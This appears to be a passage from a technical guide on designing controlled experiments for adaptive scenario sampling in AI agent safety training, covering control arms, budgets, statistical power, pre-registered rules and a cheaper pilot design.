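| Arm | Category shares | Scenarios within a category |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% each throughout | Random draws from the pool |
| Average shares | Fixed at the average shares of the "adaptive, fixed pool" runs | Random draws from the pool |
| Average shares, new scenarios | Fixed at the average shares of the "adaptive, new scenarios" runs | New scenarios, each used once |
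| Borrowed schedule | Copied step by step from an "adaptive, fixed pool" run with another seed | Random draws from the pool |
| Adaptive, new scenarios | Follow recent failures | New scenarios, each used once |
| Adaptive, fixed pool | Follow recent failures | Random draws from the pool |
| Failure replay | Follow recent failures | Half the draws go to pool scenarios the agent recently failed |
| Shuffled labels | Follow recent failures in five random groups of scenarios | Random draws from the pool |

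The adaptive runs come first because the average-share and borrowed-schedule arms use their records. Every arm has to treat zero-gradient groups the same way, because Ramesh and colleagues found that replacing those groups can help more than adaptive shares do.

In the failure-replay arm, the sampler estimates category failure rates only from its random draws, which avoids the bias from oversampling hard scenarios.

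### What each comparison isolates

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Average shares against uniform | Better shares |
| Borrowed schedule against average shares | Changing the shares over time |
| Adaptive, fixed pool against borrowed schedule | Responding to this agent's own failures |
| Adaptive against average shares, both with new scenarios | Responding during training, without any repetition |
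| Adaptive, fixed pool against adaptive, new scenarios | The finite pool |
| Failure replay against adaptive, fixed pool | Repeating hard scenarios |
| Adaptive, fixed pool against shuffled labels | Using real categories |

Suppose the failure rate on fresh data-leakage scenarios ends at 12 percent with uniform shares, 7 percent with average shares, 6 percent with a borrowed schedule and 5 percent with adaptive sampling from the pool. Of the seven-point reduction, five points come from better shares, one from changing them over time, and one from responding to the agent's own failures. A fixed mixture could provide most of the gain, although in this case finding the right shares took an adaptive run.

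*Population Based Augmentation* (2019) made a similar comparison in image classification. Its algorithm learns a schedule for altering training images, for example by shearing them or inverting their colours, and then applies that schedule to new models. On one network, the test error was 2.58 percent with the schedule, 2.66 percent with its stages in random order, and 2.89 percent with a constant mixture that weighted each stage by its length. The timing seems to have mattered, even though the schedule did not respond to the new model. However, each alternative was run only once. The error with the original schedule had a standard deviation of 0.06 points over five runs, so the gap for the random order could easily be chance, while the gap for the constant mixture is about five standard deviations.

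Psychologists call the borrowed schedule a yoked control. Two learners get the same treatment, but it is adapted to only one of them. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* (Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2024) used this design with 62 medical students who played an emergency-medicine game. One student in each pair received help based on their own play, and the other received exactly the same help. The two groups showed no clear differences, but the help also happened to suit the second student's needs in 64.9 percent of scenarios.

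Two copies of one agent trained on the same pool are probably more alike than two students are, so in each borrowed-schedule run the sampler should also calculate, but not apply, the shares it would have chosen. If these stay close to the borrowed shares, a tie between the two arms is only weak evidence that responding to failures doesn't help.

Random groups of scenarios have nearly equal failure rates, so shares in the shuffled-label arm stay close to 20 percent. This arm tests whether some other effect of the adaptive code, such as small random changes in the mixture, produces the gain. It doesn't test whether concentrating on any one category would help as much as concentrating on the weakest. A team could test that by assigning the real adaptive shares to the wrong categories.

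Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning at the Right Pace*, ran a shuffled control on mathematics problems. Their method groups about 11,500 problems into 64 clusters by similarity and adapts each cluster's share. Within each cluster, it looks for problems the model solves about half the time. Unlike a failure-based sampler, it favours clusters with high success rates. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 21.6 percent accuracy on seven benchmarks with uniform sampling, 28.1 percent with the real clusters, 26.6 percent with random clusters and 27.1 percent with all problems in a single cluster. Random clusters kept about three quarters of the gain, probably because selecting problems by difficulty works in any cluster.

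*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) reports a similar result for image classifiers whose training set grew during training. On standard benchmarks, adding examples in random order worked at least as well as adding them from easy to hard. Easy-to-hard order did help when training time was short or the data were noisy.

Random controls can also show when a selection rule adds nothing. In *DataFlex-RL*, Liang and colleagues tested three rules for choosing which rollouts or groups to train on, comparing each with a random selection of the same size. The rules scored 53.8, 53.4 and 52.9 percent, and their random counterparts scored 54.3, 50.9 and 52.3 percent. With three seeds and standard deviations of up to 3 points, none of these differences is convincing.

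Under adaptive sampling, an arm trained on a fixed pool of scenarios and an arm trained on new ones may differ in each category's share of training, as well as in repetition. An agent that memorizes pool scenarios appears to improve, so the sampler may move training away from their category too early. Giving both arms the same recorded schedule would remove the difference in category shares but would require another arm.

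### Random synthesis as a control

In the new-scenario arms, the generator writes scenarios without using the agent's failures. A team could instead have it write scenarios that resemble those failures, as *SwS* does for mathematics. That method needs its own control, with an equal number of new scenarios based on randomly chosen scenarios.

Yuan and Qian (2026) include such a control in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*. Their system, Forge, improves the prompts of a language-model program without changing the model's weights. It groups failed attempts by cause, such as reading only the first page of a list of results, and writes new training examples for each cause. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks of reasoning, question answering and tool use, none of which concerns safety. Each row adds a component to the system in the row above.

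| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original prompts | 55.7% |
| Prompt search on the original examples | 64.2% |
| New examples based on randomly chosen ones | 62.4% |
| Record of failures grouped by cause | 68.2% |
| Guided variations on each failure | 72.2% |

Adding examples at random lowered the score slightly, so a larger training set does not explain Forge's gain. But the next step changes two things at once, because the record of failures both directs the generator to failed examples and describes what went wrong. Generating examples from random failures, without the descriptions, would separate the two effects.

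Yuan and Qian also trained a model's weights with GRPO, with and without Forge's examples, using 100 steps and 800 groups each time. The extra examples raised test scores from 57 to 65 percent on HotPotQA (questions that require several searches), from 69 to 73 percent on FiNER-139 (labels for financial figures) and from 43 to 51 percent on LawBench (criminal charges). This comparison has no random-synthesis arm, and the extra examples also reduced repetition, so less memorization could explain part of the gain. On HotPotQA, 800 groups cover the 100 original examples eight times each, but cover the enlarged set of 180 only about 4.4 times each.

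The evidence is also thin, with one seed and 100 test questions per benchmark. If the scores are independent, the average gain of 6.7 points is about 1.7 standard errors.

### Predictions for three explanations

Suppose the failure-replay arm's training curve falls faster than the average-share arm's. The table lists the results each explanation of this difference predicts for failure replay. Except in the first row, all results come from new rollouts after training and are relative to the average-share arm.

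| Test | Generalization | Memorization | Measurement artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled items, in the sampler's own records | Failure rate falls | Failure rate falls | Failure rate falls |
| Resampled items, new rollouts | Lower failure rate | Much lower failure rate | No difference |
| Fresh scenarios from familiar templates | Lower failure rate | No difference, or higher | No difference |
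| New templates | Lower failure rate, perhaps by less | No difference, or higher | No difference |
| Harmless versions of resampled items | Same completion rate | Completion rate may fall | Same completion rate |
| Other harmless tasks | Same completion rate | Same completion rate | Same completion rate |

The harmless version of a resampled item keeps the names, files and wording but removes the hazard. An agent that has learned to treat one file name as a sign of a trap may refuse this version too. An agent that has become more cautious in general would show the results in the generalization column on hazardous scenarios, but would complete fewer of the other harmless tasks.

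Some results will fall between those listed in the columns, because an agent can memorize some scenarios and generalize from others. The size of each difference therefore matters as well as its direction.

The resampled items are those that each replay run drew most often. New rollouts remove the regression to the mean described earlier. A smaller bias remains because the list favours scenarios that this agent found hard. This bias makes failure replay look slightly worse than it is, so it cannot create a false win for replay.

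### An invented example

All figures in this example are invented. Data leakage receives 35 percent of the 12,800 draws in a run, or 4,480. Adaptive sampling from the fixed pool draws each of the 200 scenarios about 22 times. Failure replay draws 40 of them about 67 times each and the other 160 about 11 times each. The table shows the results after training.

| Test | Average shares | Adaptive, fixed pool | Failure replay |
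|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the 40 resampled items | 34% | 30% | 4% |
| Failure rate on the other 160 pool scenarios | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| Failure rate on the whole pool | 14.8% | 13.2% | 10.4% |
| Failure rate on fresh scenarios | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Failure rate on new templates | 19% | 17% | 22% |
| Completion of harmless versions of resampled items | 90% | 89% | 68% |
| Completion of other harmless tasks | 91% | 90% | 90% |

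Failure replay does better on the pool but worse on fresh scenarios. Its training log looks even better than its pool results because 60 percent of its draws in this category go to the 40 resampled items. The log shows a failure rate of about 7 percent, while the rate on fresh scenarios is 18 percent. The agent's low completion rate on harmless versions of the resampled items suggests that it recognizes surface details of those scenarios.

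Adaptive sampling from the fixed pool does slightly better than average shares on every hazardous test, with almost no loss on harmless tasks. This is consistent with generalization, but the differences are small, at 1 to 4 points. Even the 4-point gap between failure replay and adaptive sampling on fresh scenarios is only about 1.9 standard errors, with one run per arm and 600 test scenarios.

### Equal budgets

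Every arm gets 102,400 rollouts, including probes and discarded groups. An arm that uses 17,600 of them for probes therefore trains for 331 steps instead of 400. Test rollouts don't count towards this limit, because they are the same for every arm and the sampler never uses them.

The average-share arms need a separate compute calculation because their shares come from the adaptive runs. The team can ignore the compute used by those runs when it is trying to find out what causes a gain. A developer choosing a method should include it, or include the compute needed to find good shares another way.

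New scenarios also take money and time to produce, which a count of rollouts leaves out. In an audit of four benchmarks, Forge accepted 234 of 270 proposed examples. At that rate, a team would need about 14,800 proposals to supply one run with 12,800 new scenarios.

Matching methods by time is one way to include such overhead. In *F4R*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave three methods an hour each to prepare training data for a robot arm. One method spent the hour collecting corrective demonstrations on the real robot. The other two spent 50 minutes reconstructing the scene in simulation and 10 minutes collecting simulated experience. These two used the same model, settings and number of rollouts, but one varied the simulated scenes broadly and the other, F4R, varied them around diagnosed failures.

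| Training data | Success in familiar conditions | Success in conditions where the robot had failed |
|---|---|---|
| Real demonstrations | 91.25% | 71.25% |
| Broadly varied simulation | 87.5% | 77.5% |
| Simulation around failures (F4R) | 93.75% | 90% |

The two simulation methods are the closer parallel to safety sampling because they differ only in their training scenes. With 20 trials on each of four tasks, the 12.5-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. The test conditions resemble the failures F4R trained on, so they correspond to new scenarios from familiar templates. Yu and colleagues vary each reconstructed failure because training on a single version may cause overfitting, which is also a risk with failure replay.

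Time budgets also have problems. The workspace reconstruction in *F4R* took 25 to 30 minutes but is reusable, so a second round of training would need less preparation. Time also depends on the hardware, which had to run 256 simulated environments in parallel. A safety experiment can give each method the same number of rollouts and report hours and scenario-writing effort separately.

Yuan and Qian show how hard exact matching can be. They counted how many times Forge ran the task program and used that count as a ceiling for the competing methods, but one competitor could exceed it slightly and another could stop early. The count also excludes the model calls Forge uses to write and check examples.

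Each arm should get the same amount of tuning too. *Curriculum Learning with Adam* (2023) found that training in a planned order helped only when the settings were poorly chosen, and that ordinary training did as well or better with proper tuning. In the safety experiment, each arm gets the same number of pilot runs to choose its learning rate, using seeds and validation scenarios that the main experiment doesn't use.

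### Test size and number of runs

Telling a failure rate of 5 percent from one of 2 percent takes many test rollouts. The earlier sample-size formula gives

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.98}{0.03^2} \approx 585$$

independent rollouts per arm and category.

Testing many categories raises the number of rollouts needed. If 20 categories have no real difference between two arms, independent tests at the 5 percent level will find at least one false difference about 64 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The requirement then rises from 585 rollouts to about 870 for five tests and 1,110 for 20. Comparisons between arms count as tests too, so four comparisons in five categories also make 20. A team can avoid most of this increase by naming one weak category and one comparison as primary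 before training and treating the rest as exploratory.

These figures assume that all agents in an arm have the same true failure rate, but runs with different seeds differ. Detecting a 3-point difference 80 percent of the time requires the standard error of the difference to be about 1.07 points. If the true rates of runs in an arm have a standard deviation of 2 points, variation between runs alone contributes 1.63 points with three runs per arm, so no number of test rollouts would be enough. With 12 runs per arm, it contributes 0.82 points, and about 120 test rollouts per run and category are enough. The design uses 12 runs per arm, as Liang and colleagues did in their main comparison, and gives matching runs in different arms the same seed.

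Each agent attempts each test scenario only once, which avoids the design effect of repeated rollouts. But the agents all attempt the same scenarios, so the analysis has to cluster errors by scenario. One way to do this is with a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time drawing whole training runs and whole scenarios at random with replacement.

Results on scenarios from the same template are also correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, 600 scenarios from 10 templates give about as much information as 87 independent scenarios, while 600 from 60 templates give about as much as 316. For the new-template test, writing more templates is therefore more useful than writing more scenarios from each.

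### Rules to set before training

The team writes down its thresholds, comparisons and exclusions before the first main run. Every 40 steps, each agent attempts 200 fresh scenarios per category, the same ones for all arms. A category closes at the first of three consecutive evaluations that together show at most 20 failures in 600 attempts, provided that the completion rate on harmless tasks is no more than 3 percentage points below its starting level. An agent with a true failure rate of 5 percent would pass any one set of three evaluations only about 3 percent of the time, while an agent with a rate of 2 percent would nearly always pass. The category reopens if the failure rate averages above 5 percent over three later consecutive evaluations.

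Some runs will never close a category. The team keeps these runs in the analysis, along with any that crash. It can rank all runs by closing step, with the unclosed ones tied for last, and compare the arms with a rank test. The final evaluation tests the last checkpoint of each run, not the best one, on scenarios that were not used for sampling, tuning or the regular evaluations.

Experimenters also need to define the summary score in advance. Liang and colleagues scored nine training methods once on 12 benchmarks, with equal weight for mathematics, logic and science, and again on six benchmarks that were mostly mathematics. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so choosing the summary after seeing the results could have changed which method ranked first. For a safety experiment, the main result could be the failure rate in the category that was weakest at the start, measured on a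 separate set of scenarios.

Other checks catch faults in the experiment itself. In *DataFlex-RL*, an early evaluator gave some mathematics tasks a score of zero because it did not support them, and 12 early runs fed two adaptive rules the wrong signal. Liang and colleagues excluded the affected results and confirmed from the logs that the adaptive rules had changed the mixture. A safety team should make the same check in its logs, because a run in which the mixture barely changed cannot show whether adaptation helps.

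The team also needs to check that no test scenario has a near-copy in the training data. Liang and colleagues searched for shared runs of 13 words or characters and found none, but this method can miss paraphrases. Yuan and Qian had a language model compare the meaning of every generated example with the validation and test questions, then checked a random tenth by hand, and also found no matches.

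### A cheaper version

The full design takes 96 training runs and about 9.8 million rollouts. A small team could start with three arms: uniform, adaptive with a fixed pool, and failure replay. With five runs per arm and 200 steps of 128 rollouts, this takes 384,000 rollouts, about 4 percent of the full design. The pool should also shrink, from 1,000 scenarios to 250, so that the adaptive arm still draws each data-leakage scenario about 22 times. With the original pool, it would draw each only about six times, and memorization might not appear.

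The average-share arm comes next, but only if adaptive sampling beats uniform sampling. The borrowed schedule can also wait for that result. *Self-controlled practice and nudging during structural learning of a novel control interface*, on how people learn to use a new device, explains that a yoked group is useful only when learners who choose their own practice do better than learners given a random order, since otherwise there is no advantage to explain.

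With five runs per arm, the smaller experiment would often miss differences smaller than about 4 points. It can show whether adaptive sampling helps on fresh scenarios and whether failure replay leads to memorization, but it cannot measure the effect of the finite pool or of using real categories. Many categories may not close within 200 steps, so the experiment would have to compare failure rates at the last step instead of times to threshold.

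A team without the budget for new training can test saved checkpoints from an existing adaptive run. The team would test each checkpoint on the most resampled scenarios, on fresh ones from the same templates, and on harmless versions of both. If the failure rate keeps falling on the resampled scenarios but levels off on the fresh ones, the agent is probably memorizing. Without a fixed-mixture run for comparison, the team cannot tell whether adaptive sampling was faster.
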